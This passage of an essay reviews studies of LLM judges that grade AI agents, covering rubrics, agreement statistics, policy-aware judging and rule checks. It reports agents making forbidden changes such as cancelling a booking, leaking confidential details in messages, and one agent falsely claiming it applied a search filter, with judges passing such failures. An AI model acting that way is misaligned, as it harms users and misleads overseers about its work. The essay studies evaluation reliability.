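A judge needs almost no knowledge of New Hampshire law to fill in this table, because it mostly has to notice whether a case name or an argument appears in the answer. A lawyer supplied the legal knowledge earlier by deciding that *Glik* was essential and that citing *Gerring* was a mistake. Without the list, a lay reader might well take the reference to *Gerring* as a sign of careful research.

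The rubric is also reusable. Akyürek and colleagues evaluated 20 models on every task three times. That took over a million yes-or-no marks, more than any panel of lawyers would make.

### Tests against a second expert

To check the marks, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three LLM judges mark the same answers, written by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 101 of the tasks. The two experts agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.589. The average kappa with the two experts was 0.603 for OpenAI's o4-mini, 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and somewhat lower, 0.535, for Claude Haiku 4.5. On macro F1, which gives met and unmet criteria equal weight, the experts scored slightly higher than all three models. These differences are too small to show that anyone is better. The researchers chose o4-mini because it was cheap.

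In *ClawTrack*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to grade agents. Their judge scores each turn of an agent's transcript on four questions: whether the agent is pursuing the right goal, whether it wastes effort, how well it uses what it has found, and whether it checks its results. Human experts wrote rubrics for 40 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 worked out general principles from these and wrote rubrics for the other 280 tasks, and people then reviewed the rubrics it wrote.

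A grader of agents can also learn from written criteria about rules it would otherwise miss. In one ClawTrack task, the user asks the agent to delete every to-do item with "Test" in its title. The agent is supposed to list the matching items and ask for confirmation first. If it deletes them straight away, it scores zero, even though it did what the user asked. A grader that saw only the request and the result would probably pass it.

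Three professionals, with backgrounds in software engineering, data analysis and compliance auditing, scored 50 turns using the same rubrics as the judge. The judge agreed with them at a kappa of 0.851, and they agreed with each other at 0.874. Both figures are much higher than those for law and finance. Two possible reasons are that the rubrics describe what each score looks like on each task and that the annotators had a practice session together first.

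However, the comparison slightly favours the judge. Wu and colleagues compared the judge with the average of the three people's scores, whereas 0.874 measures how closely the people agreed with one another. An average is usually easier to agree with than a single person because averaging reduces the effect of individual mistakes. The method from He and colleagues would correct this by also comparing each person with the rest of the panel.

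Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026) graded people instead of AI systems in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, but the work resembles reading an agent's transcript. Each participant spent half an hour on a group task with simulated teammates. Two education specialists scored the conversations for conflict resolution and project management, using a scale of 1 to 4 or marking that there was too little evidence to score. Even after several rounds of calibration, their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.45 to 0.64 on roughly 90 conversations that both rated. A judge built on Google's Gemini agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

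This judge had help that a new human expert would not have had. Gemini rated every turn 20 times, and the researchers used the specialists' own scores to fit a statistical model that turned these ratings into a mark for the whole conversation. Although they tested the judge on conversations left out of the fitting, it had learned from the others how these particular specialists arrive at an overall mark. A company could reasonably build its judge the same way, but the result is weaker evidence about a model that receives only a rubric.

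Together, the three studies make a good case that a model can apply an expert's rubric about as consistently as an expert can. But the ClawTrack sample is small, and one of the three judges in law and finance fell short, so a developer still has to check the particular model.

### Faults that are not on the list

Experts had already chosen what each of these judges should look for, so none of the judges graded without context. An experienced lawyer reading a memo decides what matters in the case and then checks whether the memo deals with it. The studies test only the second step, because the rubrics already covered the first.

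The second expert in PRBench graded answers against the same criteria as the model judge. Neither could deduct points for a fault that the rubric left out, so some of their agreement may come from the shared rubric. If Akyürek and colleagues had instead asked the experts whether they would send each answer to a client, the experts might have rejected some that scored well.

This can happen because the scoring formula deducts points for an error only if a criterion describes it. Suppose an answer to the wiretapping question cites a court decision that the model made up. The answer loses no points, because no criterion in that rubric penalises invented cases in general. A lawyer writing a rubric can anticipate a misplaced reference to *State v. Gerring*, but she can't list every case a model might invent.

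Akyürek and colleagues tried to make the rubrics complete by telling the experts that the criteria should together cover all aspects of a perfect response, and by having others review the work. Independent experts then endorsed 93.9% of the criteria as sound. This is reassuring, but it doesn't measure how much the rubrics omit. To measure that, someone would have to give experts the answers without the rubrics, collect every fault they found, and count how many the rubrics covered.

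### Errors that mostly go one way

A judge can also agree with experts as often as they agree with each other while making a different kind of mistake. Suppose that 20 of 100 outputs are faulty, and two experts, working independently, each catch 16 of the faulty ones and wrongly flag 4 of the good ones. On average, they will agree on 86 of the 100. A judge that catches only 10 of the faulty outputs and never flags a good one will also agree with either expert on 86, on average. Its recall is 0.50, compared with 0.80 for the experts.

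Kappa works better here: it is 0.56 between the two experts and 0.46 between the judge and either expert. But judges with equal kappas can also have different recalls, as the strict and lenient judges did earlier.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether office agents leak confidential information when they write messages for their users. For instance, an agent might have to send a colleague feedback on his code after retrieving notes that also mention a plan to delay his promotion. For each sensitive item, an LLM judge decides whether the agent's message disclosed it. The judge is therefore told exactly what to look for.

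Three employees with corporate privacy training judged a sample of the same cases as the judge. They agreed with each other 84 to 86% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 83 to 91% of the time, so it meets the standard of a second expert. It matched their majority verdict 88% of the time. But in 38 of the 43 mismatches, the judge missed a disclosure that the majority had seen. In the other five, it reported a disclosure that the majority had not.

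Fu and colleagues rightly conclude that their reported leakage rates are a lower bound, but they expect the true rates to be only "modestly higher". The gap could be larger. If the 43 mismatches make up 12% of the judgements, there were about 360 judgements in all. The judge's net undercount was 33 of these, or about nine percentage points. By comparison, the average leakage rates they report for nine models run from 6 to 27%. If the sample is typical of the whole benchmark, GPT-5's reported rate of 11% should be about 20%.

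Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found a much stronger bias towards approval. They asked 14 models to write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and had each model judge the feedback from all 14. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, because it suggested something wrong or referred to code that wasn't there. The judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback in most cases, but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

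A judge with those two figures would be right about 91% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be only about 0.60. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but wrongly failed 16% of the valid feedback, both the highest rates of any judge.

Adding more judges did not help much. A majority vote of all 14 caught only 19% of the invalid feedback, because most of the judges shared the same bias. The share rose to 31% when Jain and colleagues rejected any item that at least four judges marked invalid, but they needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

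The paper's most accurate method uses human-labelled feedback from five models to estimate each judge's error rates, then corrects the failure rate that the judges report. The largest error in the corrected rates was 1.2 percentage points. This helps someone choose between models, but it doesn't change individual verdicts, so the student still receives the wrong advice.

Defenders of rubrics can fairly answer that these judges had no expert's criteria for each program. They had the assignment, the tests and the student's code, and had to work out what was wrong. A teacher could have written that valid feedback on a particular program must mention the loop that stops too early. Jain and colleagues did not test whether such a criterion would have helped, and their newest judges date from 2025. Their study is best read as a warning that high agreement can be misleading when failures are rare,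 whatever information the judge is given.

### The appeal-board exam

A Polish experiment did give its AI judge official criteria. Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, sit an exam in which they write a judgment on an invented case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models take the exam, and the official committee marked their papers. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to mark the same papers, giving it the correct legal analysis of the case and eight criteria from the committee's documents, with the points available for each.

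| Author of the paper | Legal provisions, out of 30: committee / GPT-4o | Language, out of 10: committee / GPT-4o | Total, out of 100: committee / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 / 28 | 7 / 8 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 / 28 | 7 / 8 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a Polish model) | 0 / 28 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so the committee failed all three papers and GPT-4o comfortably passed them. The committee found citations of articles that don't exist, real articles applied to the wrong point and, in GPT-4.1's paper, a legal problem that the case did not raise. It admitted that some of the writing had looked professional at first glance. GPT-4o's marks for language were close to the committee's on two of the papers, but its overall marks for the three papers were nearly the same, while the committee's were up to 29 points apart.

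The wording of the criteria may explain part of this. For the 30 points on legal provisions, GPT-4o had to decide whether the paper used existing, necessary and applicable laws, but the criterion did not specify which laws qualified. A PRBench author would have named the article that governs the case and asked whether the paper applied it. GPT-4o had the correct analysis, but it had to turn that analysis into specific checks itself, and apparently it did not.

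The experiment was small, with three papers on one case and a judge from 2024. No second committee graded the papers, so nobody knows how much two sets of examiners would have differed, but ordinary disagreement is very unlikely to explain the gap between an 8 and an 85.

People who hold this view can reply that they only claimed models grade as well as experts when the rubric is good, and that this rubric was poor. That is reasonable as long as they can say in advance which rubrics are good. Otherwise they could blame the rubric for any failure. PRBench's rules help because anyone can use them to check beforehand whether a criterion covers a single point and contains the information needed to mark it.

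### Adding what the rubric missed

The best answer to the problem of unlisted faults is that rubrics can be extended. When someone finds a new kind of failure, an expert adds a line for it, and the judge checks every later output against that line. The organisation also keeps the knowledge when the expert leaves. Finding a new kind of failure would be easy for the food-ordering agent, because its judge repeatedly flagged confirmation problems that its rubric had no category for.

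Globerson and colleagues revised their rubrics wherever the experts disagreed or found the wording ambiguous. In a separate test, they graded creative work by 280 students, using 100 submissions to improve the rubric and the judge's prompt. On the other 180, the judge and the human experts agreed with a kappa of 0.66 on individual items, and their total scores correlated at 0.88. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their four questions leave out how an agent communicates with its user, and they encourage others to add more.

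This answer works well for failures that recur, but somebody has to notice each failure the first time, and that person can't be working only from the rubric. Experts would spend less time marking and more time reading outputs that the judge had passed. How much work this saves depends on how often new kinds of failure turn up, which none of these studies measured.

New failures matter less on a fixed set of tasks, where an expert can refine the rubric for each question until it is thorough. But a deployed agent receives requests that nobody has written a rubric for. Having a model write the rubrics, as Wu and colleagues do, only partly solves this problem, because they give the model a reference solution for each task, which a live service rarely has.

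An organisation can instead write general criteria, such as asking for confirmation before deleting anything, that apply to requests nobody has seen yet. Some of these are as easy to check as a case citation. Others, like the Polish criterion on applicable law, cover every case only because they leave the judge to work out what each one requires. To do that, the judge needs the knowledge the rubric was meant to supply.

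## The case that more information often leaves a judge's verdicts unchanged

When a rubric leaves too much for the judge to work out, a developer can add the missing information to the prompt. People who hold the third view doubt that this helps much, because the judge may not use the information. For example, a judge with the airline's whole policy in its prompt may still grade how smoothly the conversation went. If this view is right, a few lines of code that check the one fact that matters can judge more accurately than a model given all the relevant information.

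To use a policy, a grader has to notice that a rule applies to the case, find it among dozens of others, look up the facts it depends on, and let the result outweigh a good general impression. A slip at any of these steps can leave the verdict unchanged. But extra information does sometimes change verdicts. On Kumar and colleagues' datasets, showing the judge the source raised its recall by 0.32.

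### The same conversations, graded four ways

Im ran the most direct test, on the suite of simulated customer-service tasks that produced the cancelled booking. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, acted as agents on 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks. Im ran each task 24 times, varying the agent's model and safeguards, for a total of 2,160 conversations. Four automatic graders scored every conversation, and two people labelled a sample of 120.

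| Grader | What it sees of the conversation | Policy? | What it gets from the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database check | The final state of the data and the actions taken | No | The correct final state and the required actions |
| LLM judge | The customer's instructions, the messages and the tool calls | No | Nothing |
| LLM judge with policy | The same | Yes | Nothing |
| Rule check | Whether the agent changed any data | No | Whether the task called for a change |
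| Two people | The customer's situation, the messages, the tool calls and the changes made | Yes | Nothing |

The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, graded each conversation twice, and Im counted a split decision as a pass. The two verdicts matched 98.2% of the time, but the judge agreed with the database check on only 56.2% of conversations. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the database check failed, and failed only 17 that the check passed.

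These counts imply that the judge passed about 96% of all conversations, and such a high pass rate also makes it easy to be consistent. A judge that passed every conversation unread would have matched the database check 53.4% of the time, so reading the transcripts raised this judge's agreement with the check by less than three percentage points.

Im needed human labels because the database check can be wrong. For each conversation, the two annotators judged whether the agent correctly handled a legitimate request or properly refused an illegitimate one, whether it complied with the policy, and whether its decision to change the data or leave them alone was right. The sample deliberately covered different patterns of disagreement between the graders, so Im weighted the results to estimate rates for all 2,160 conversations.

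On the first question, task correctness, the judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all conversations without the policy and 37.8% with it. The annotators faulted about 43% of conversations on this question, so the judge caught roughly 8% of the faulted conversations without the policy and 12% with it. Its few false fails disappeared, and overall agreement rose by about four points, which was statistically significant. But on whether the agent had followed the policy, where the document should have helped most, agreement went from 67.2% to 67.1%.

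That last comparison is weak evidence, because the annotators found policy compliance hard to judge too. They agreed on 65% of conversations at first and 74% after a meeting to align their criteria, with a kappa of only about 0.3 both times. Answering "compliant" for every conversation would have matched their final labels 68.8% of the time, slightly more often than any of the four automatic graders did.

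The clearest failures were 11 conversations in which the agent made a change it should have refused. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. For these verdicts, Im had cut each tool result after 600 characters and removed the middle of long transcripts, which might have removed booking details the judge needed. When Im supplied the full transcripts, the judge still passed 10 without the policy and all 11 with it.

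Every version of the judge received the customer's instructions, which may have contributed. The instructions made clear what the customer wanted, and giving a customer the cancellation they asked for looks like a success. This is only a guess, but removing the instructions from the prompt could test it.

### A stronger judge becomes too strict

GPT-4.1-mini is a small model from April 2025, so Im regraded the 120 labelled conversations with GPT-4.1 and with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger reasoning model. All the LLM judges in the next table had full transcripts. "Wrong decisions" are the 53 conversations in which the annotators faulted the agent's decision on whether to change the data, and "fully correct" conversations are the 55 that they approved on all three questions. The last column averages the share of wrong decisions caught and the share of fully correct conversations passed. This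 average is useful for comparing graders on this sample, which was not drawn to represent ordinary conversations.

| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0.57 |
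| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 | 0.62 |
| Rule check | 0 | 24 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Database check | 0 | 40 | 9 | 0.80 |

The policy made almost no difference for the two weaker models, but it made Sol stricter. With the policy, Sol caught every forbidden change and nearly every wrong decision, but it also gave failing grades to 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right. On these labels, the policy made Sol worse at telling good conversations from bad ones.

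*PROBE* (2026) reports a similar result for an LLM judge checking tool-using agents against four policies. The judge flagged 159 of 207 cases as violations, but by human consensus only 42 were. It caught 38 of those 42 but wrongly flagged 121 of the other 165, a specificity of 0.27. Sol, when given the policy, also passed 27% of the fully correct conversations.

Sol may have been less mistaken than the table suggests. Im's annotators agreed to judge compliance by how things stood at the end of the conversation and to forgive missteps that the agent had corrected. A judge that reads the policy literally would count some of those missteps as failures. Rabinovich and colleagues found hidden violations on the airline tasks, which show that agents often break the procedure and still reach a correct result. Someone could check how much this matters by reading Sol's reasons for failing the 40 conversations.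 If most of those reasons describe real breaches of procedure, adding a sentence to the prompt to explain the annotators' standard might fix much of the problem.

### A check that needs one fact

The rule check uses no language model. It fails a conversation if the agent changed the data when the task didn't call for a change, or made no change when the task called for one. It therefore fails the agent that cancelled the booking.

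The rule check was bound to get a perfect score on the 11 forbidden changes because of how Im selected them. Im counted a conversation among the 11 if the annotators faulted the agent's decision and the agent had made a change that the task did not call for. The rule check fails every conversation with such a change, whereas the judges could miss one.

It is fairer to test the rule check on all 53 wrong decisions. It caught 24 of them, made up of the 11 forbidden changes and 13 necessary changes that the agent failed to make. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent made a change when the task called for one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. For example, an agent that moved a passenger to the wrong flight would pass the check. Sol without the policy caught 34 of the 53, though with more false alarms. After weighting, the rule check matched the annotators on this question 70.8%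 of the time and Sol 67.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The rule check did about as well as the best judge, and it costs almost nothing to run. But it takes its one fact from the answer key, which a live service doesn't have. Im suggests that a company could write down, for each type of request, whether a change should follow. This would work for requests that the company always or never grants. But whether the airline should cancel a booking depends on its four conditions. Code could check most of these against the company's records, but the insurance condition also depends on why the customer wants to cancel, which the agent may only learn from the conversation. As with a rubric, someone who knows the airline would still have to supply the knowledge, although code would then apply it every time.

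The study has other limits. All the judges came from one company and used the same basic prompt. With only 11 cases, even a judge that passes all of them might have a true pass rate as low as about 72% on such changes, and because Im ran each task many times, the 11 may come from fewer than 11 tasks. The two annotators were Im and a colleague, although neither saw the graders' verdicts or the answer key while labelling. The results are good evidence that giving a cheap judge from 2025 the policy doesn't turn it into a policy checker, but they are much weaker evidence about the best current models.

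### Finding the rule that applies

Im's experiment shows that the policy didn't help, but it doesn't show at which step the judges failed. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined the steps more closely in *CompliBench*. They simulated 318 conversations with contact-centre agents in airlines, healthcare and insurance, and gave each judge the full set of guidelines. For each agent message, the judge had to identify the guideline that applied and decide whether the agent had broken it.

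GPT-5 caught 78% to 84% of the violations, depending on the industry. The older GPT-4o caught 51% to 57%, and Gemini 3 Pro caught 91% to 95%. These judges clearly used the guidelines, and the newer ones used them well. But even Gemini 3 Pro judged every message correctly in only about half of the conversations.

The researchers read a sample of GPT-5's errors and found that it had usually matched the message to the wrong guideline, which accounted for 180 of the 256 missed violations. The agent's mistake often looked like a proper step from another part of the procedure, so GPT-5 checked it against that step and passed it. In other cases GPT-5 found the right guideline but accepted an action that wasn't equivalent to the one required, such as continuing the conversation when the agent should have transferred the customer to a person.

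GPT-5 also marked good messages as violations because it read the rules too literally. One healthcare guideline required the agent to say that it would send an upload link to the customer's "selected contact channel". The agent said "this call channel", and GPT-5 marked a violation, although an earlier step had made the call the only channel for such links. Errors like this might explain some of Sol's false alarms.

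Yang and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by keeping only violations that an LLM judge had failed to detect, so the same models would probably catch a larger share of ordinary violations. Choosing the wrong guideline can also be harmless. In one conversation, GPT-5 attributed a polite goodbye to the rule about transfers and still correctly found no violation.

### When the judge's own answer is different

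A judge can also find the relevant information and overrule it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* with the simplest kind of help, a reference answer. They told thirteen models to grade answers to factual questions by comparing each one with the reference. They then replaced the reference with a false one, so the models should have marked an answer that matched it as correct and the true answer as incorrect.

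On science questions with a randomly chosen false reference, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. The judges erred mostly by rejecting answers that matched the reference they were given. When the false reference was plausible, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only to 77.1%.

The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was the answer the judge itself would have given, so the models could follow the instructions. The drop was also smaller for facts that change quickly, where a model's knowledge is likely to be less settled.

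Better prompts helped only partly. When the false reference was chosen at random, telling GPT-4o more explicitly to follow the reference reduced its drop on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. Reasoning seems to have given the model more opportunity to rely on its own knowledge instead of the reference.

Discounting these references was partly defensible, because they were false. In one example, the reference answer to a question about the best goalkeeper was a man who had never played football, and a human marker would probably suspect a misprint. But an organisation's own rules can look just as odd and still be right, like the airline's rule that basic-economy passengers may change cabin but not flights. A judge that relies on its general knowledge of airlines could mark an agent down for following that rule, though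 Lee and colleagues tested only factual questions, not cases like this. The problem may also be shrinking, as GPT-5's accuracy on the same science questions fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

### When the judge relies on the information too much

The opposite mistake also occurs. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four judges to check answers that cited internet technical standards, some of which had been replaced by newer ones. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and the new standard, but not any sentence announcing the replacement. In some conditions they also saw an entry from a record of which standards were still in force.

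When the record was correct, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation. A simple lookup in the record would have caught all of them, so the judges added nothing on this point. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated documents as still in force.

| Judge | Caught from the two documents alone (of 24) | Caught with the incomplete record as well (of 24) |
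|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

All four judges did worse with more information. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms about documents that a newer one had amended but not replaced. The lookup depends on someone having correctly recorded the fact it checks, and it caught none of the 24 because that fact was missing.

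These judges followed a wrong record, while those in Lee and colleagues' study rejected a wrong reference. This may be because the models were surer of their own answers to the science questions than of which technical standard had replaced which. If so, supplied information, right or wrong, changes a judge's verdict most easily when the judge has no strong answer of its own.

Extra material can do harm even when it is accurate. Kumar and colleagues found that giving a judge of news summaries the original article increased the share of its objections that were justified. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain.

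### Documents in the prompt

*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark that tests whether judges can use supplied documents. For each of its 2,000 items, the judge reads a request, the documents and two replies, then picks the better reply. The judge sees each pair twice, once in each order, and must choose correctly both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The best of 20 models, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%.

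Two of the benchmark's eight parts show the difference between having the documents and using them particularly well. In both, one reply answers the question and the other says that the documents don't contain the answer. In the first part, the documents do contain the answer, so the refusal is wrong, as it was in the case of the second storey. In the second part, the documents don't contain the answer, and the substantive reply is invented. o1 chose correctly 96% of the time in the first part but only 48% of the time in the second. Skywork-70B, a model trained for judging, scored 82% and 11%. A judge that never read the documents and always preferred the reply that gives an answer would score 100% and 0%.

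The overall score of 55.3% exaggerates the problem, though. o1 scored 15%, well below chance, on one set of questions where both answers were equally accurate and complete and the judge was supposed to prefer the shorter one. That probably reflects a bias towards long answers more than a failure to read the documents. When one answer contained claims that the documents didn't support, o1 chose the other answer 84% of the time. The benchmark also has no condition without documents, so it can't show how much they helped. The models it tested date from early 2025 or before.

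A judge can take in evidence and still give a verdict that doesn't reflect it. In one condition of *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim, then gave a verdict with the list in front of them. They could answer that the evidence was mixed. When a judge wrongly gave a one-sided verdict, it had usually listed evidence on both sides, so it hadn't overlooked that evidence. However, asking for a list may itself change how a judge behaves.

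Some unchanged verdicts are harmless because the judge was already right. *ProofPatch* (2026) describes a judge that decides whether a mathematical statement written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, means the same as the original in ordinary language. Adding evidence from automatic checks to the prompt barely changed its accuracy, which was 0.840 with the evidence and 0.845 without it. The checks had found 47 statements to be false or contradictory, but the judge already rejected 40 of them. The evidence helped slightly more when the researchers let it overrule the judge automatically, which changed seven verdicts, five of them for the better.

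### Good work that fixed rules reject

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) shows that replacing judges with rules wherever possible can have drawbacks. The team collected 1,302 attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on websites, such as shopping or posting on a forum. Six researchers who work on such agents decided whether each attempt had succeeded. The team compared these decisions with those of 12 LLM judges and of the fixed rules that the original benchmarks use.

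When the rules passed an attempt, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time, compared with less than 70% for every LLM judge. But the rules passed only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts considered successful, while a judge based on GPT-4o passed 83.1% of them. In one task, the user asked for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepts only the words "Acadia National Park", so a reply such as "The closest national park to Portland is Acadia National Park" fails.

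The next table gives the agents' success rates on WebArena, one of the benchmarks, according to each kind of grader.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The rules underestimated every agent, Claude by 24 points but Qwen by only 4, so they ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, which the experts did not. The LLM judge also ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, because it overrated Qwen.

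The judge's errors fit the idea that judges grade how well an attempt reads. In one case, the user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that it had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed to have applied it, and the judge repeated the claim.

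Lù and colleagues also varied what a judge based on GPT-4o mini could see of the final web page. When it saw only a screenshot, 64.5% of the attempts it passed were real successes. When it also saw a text description of the page's structure, the figure was 62.1%, and the researchers conclude that more information distracts the judge. But the judge recognised slightly more of the real successes when it had both, so adding the description seems to have made little difference overall.

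Im's rule check avoided most false fails because it required so little. It failed 2 of the 55 fully correct conversations, while the database check, which compares the whole final state, failed 9. A check that requires more detail catches more errors but also rejects more acceptable alternatives.

Rules also repeat any mistakes in the answer key. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench reports known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. According to Princeton, some of the answer keys had the agent cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling, so an agent that correctly refused would fail. A judge with the policy could in principle notice such a mistake, but code that only compares the result with the key cannot. Im used τ-bench's successor, which may not contain these errors.

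## Whether a stronger model can make up for missing knowledge

On Im's airline and retail conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 34 of the 53 wrong decisions without seeing the policy, while GPT-4.1-mini caught 6. Changing one line of code to use a better model is easier than collecting the right documents for every case, but it helps only if the better model could know or work out the missing fact.

### Two identical transcripts

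Two airlines could use the same agent and end up with identical transcripts in which a customer asks to cancel a ticket and the agent cancels it. If one airline allows such cancellations and the other forbids them, a grader that sees only the transcripts has no basis for judging them differently. If it gives both the same verdict, it is wrong about one of them.

Now take a hundred such transcripts, of which 70 are fine and 30 break a rule that the grader can't see. As with any failure that leaves no trace, the grader's balanced accuracy is 0.5 whatever it does. If it flags a share f of the transcripts, its expected plain accuracy is

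0.7 × (1 − f) + 0.3 × f = 0.7 − 0.4f

The most accurate rule is to pass everything, which is right 70% of the time but catches no failures. A grader can follow this rule without reading the transcripts, and the same is true of flagging everything. Flagging everything is the better rule if a missed failure is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

Kumar and colleagues state the general condition. Let w be the situation in which a system produced an output y, let a(y, w) be whether y is acceptable there, and let h(w) be what the grader gets to know about w. The grader knows enough if

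h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′) for every output y

In words, two situations may look the same to the grader only if they call for the same verdicts. Where this fails, no amount of reasoning repairs it, because processing a signal can't add information about where the signal came from. (Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality.)

The proof does not cover facts that the grader already knows. Many airlines publish their rules, so a large model may have read them in training. A model may also find hints in the transcripts. Suppose that customers mention a non-refundable fare in 60% of the bad transcripts and 20% of the good ones. A stronger model that flags every transcript with this remark has a recall of 0.60, a specificity of 0.80 and a balanced accuracy of 0.70, while a weaker model that misses the significance of the remark stays at 0.50. But if that remark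 is the only hint, no model can score above 0.70.

### Facts that a model may have learned

Accounting rules are in textbooks, so a judge could know them without help. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much it matters whether the judge does. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, spending about an hour on each. In one, a woman leases telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each year, and the task is to work out what her 2023 accounts should show. The experts spread the $21,000 evenly over the two years, so the nine months in 2023 cost $7,875, of which she still owes $4,875. A response that recorded only the $3,000 she had paid might look sensible to a reader who didn't know the rule.

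The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models from 2024 answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 responses. The professionals who had written the answers to the finance questions also marked the models' responses to them. A response counted as wrong if it contained any mistake. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

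Five of the six models then served as judges. In one version of the task, the judge saw a right response and a wrong one and had to pick the right one. The researchers varied the reference answer in the prompt: none, the judge's own answer, the expert's answer, the expert's answer edited to make it wrong, or the answer to a randomly chosen other question. The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts (kappa) on these pairs, separately for questions the judge had itself answered correctly and those it had got wrong.

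| Judge | Judge's own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
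| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Having a judge write its own reference before grading is easy, and it helps as long as the judge knows the answer. On questions GPT-4o got wrong, this lowered its kappa from 0.30 to 0.16, presumably because it was comparing correct responses with its own mistakes. These questions were probably not just hard to grade, since an expert's reference raised GPT-4o's kappa on them to 0.83 (last column). A small model such as Qwen can also grade better with an expert's reference than GPT-4o can without one.

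A model can also write the reference. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with the expert's answer and 0.61 with GPT-4o's, a difference within the margin of error. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the edited, wrong reference. The reference mainly needs to be correct, but someone has to establish that it is. MT-Bench came with GPT-4's reference answers for the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked them and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

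A stronger model helps with facts of this kind because it can answer more of the questions itself. GPT-4o got 68% of the finance questions right, and the other five models got between 35% and 52%. Current models would presumably get most of them right. The judge would then be unreliable on fewer questions, but a developer without an answer key still wouldn't know which ones.

A model that knows the answer can still be a poor judge. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had 11 models answer questions from 21 tasks and then judge the answers of three mostly weaker models. On a set of hard exam questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score as a judge of 91% where it had known the answer and 35% where it hadn't. F1 combines the share of approved answers that are right with the share of right answers that are approved. It depends heavily on how many of the answers are right,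 so the resemblance to the finance result may be misleading.

Suppose that a judge always passes 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, whatever it knows. On 100 easy questions, where 80 of the answers are right, it passes 72 right and 8 wrong answers, for an F1 of 0.90. On 100 hard questions, where only 20 are right, it passes 18 right and 32 wrong answers, for an F1 of 0.51. F1 falls only because fewer of the answers are right. Weaker models also miss most of the questions that a strong model misses, so a smaller share of right answers on those questions must explain some of the gap between 91% and 35%.

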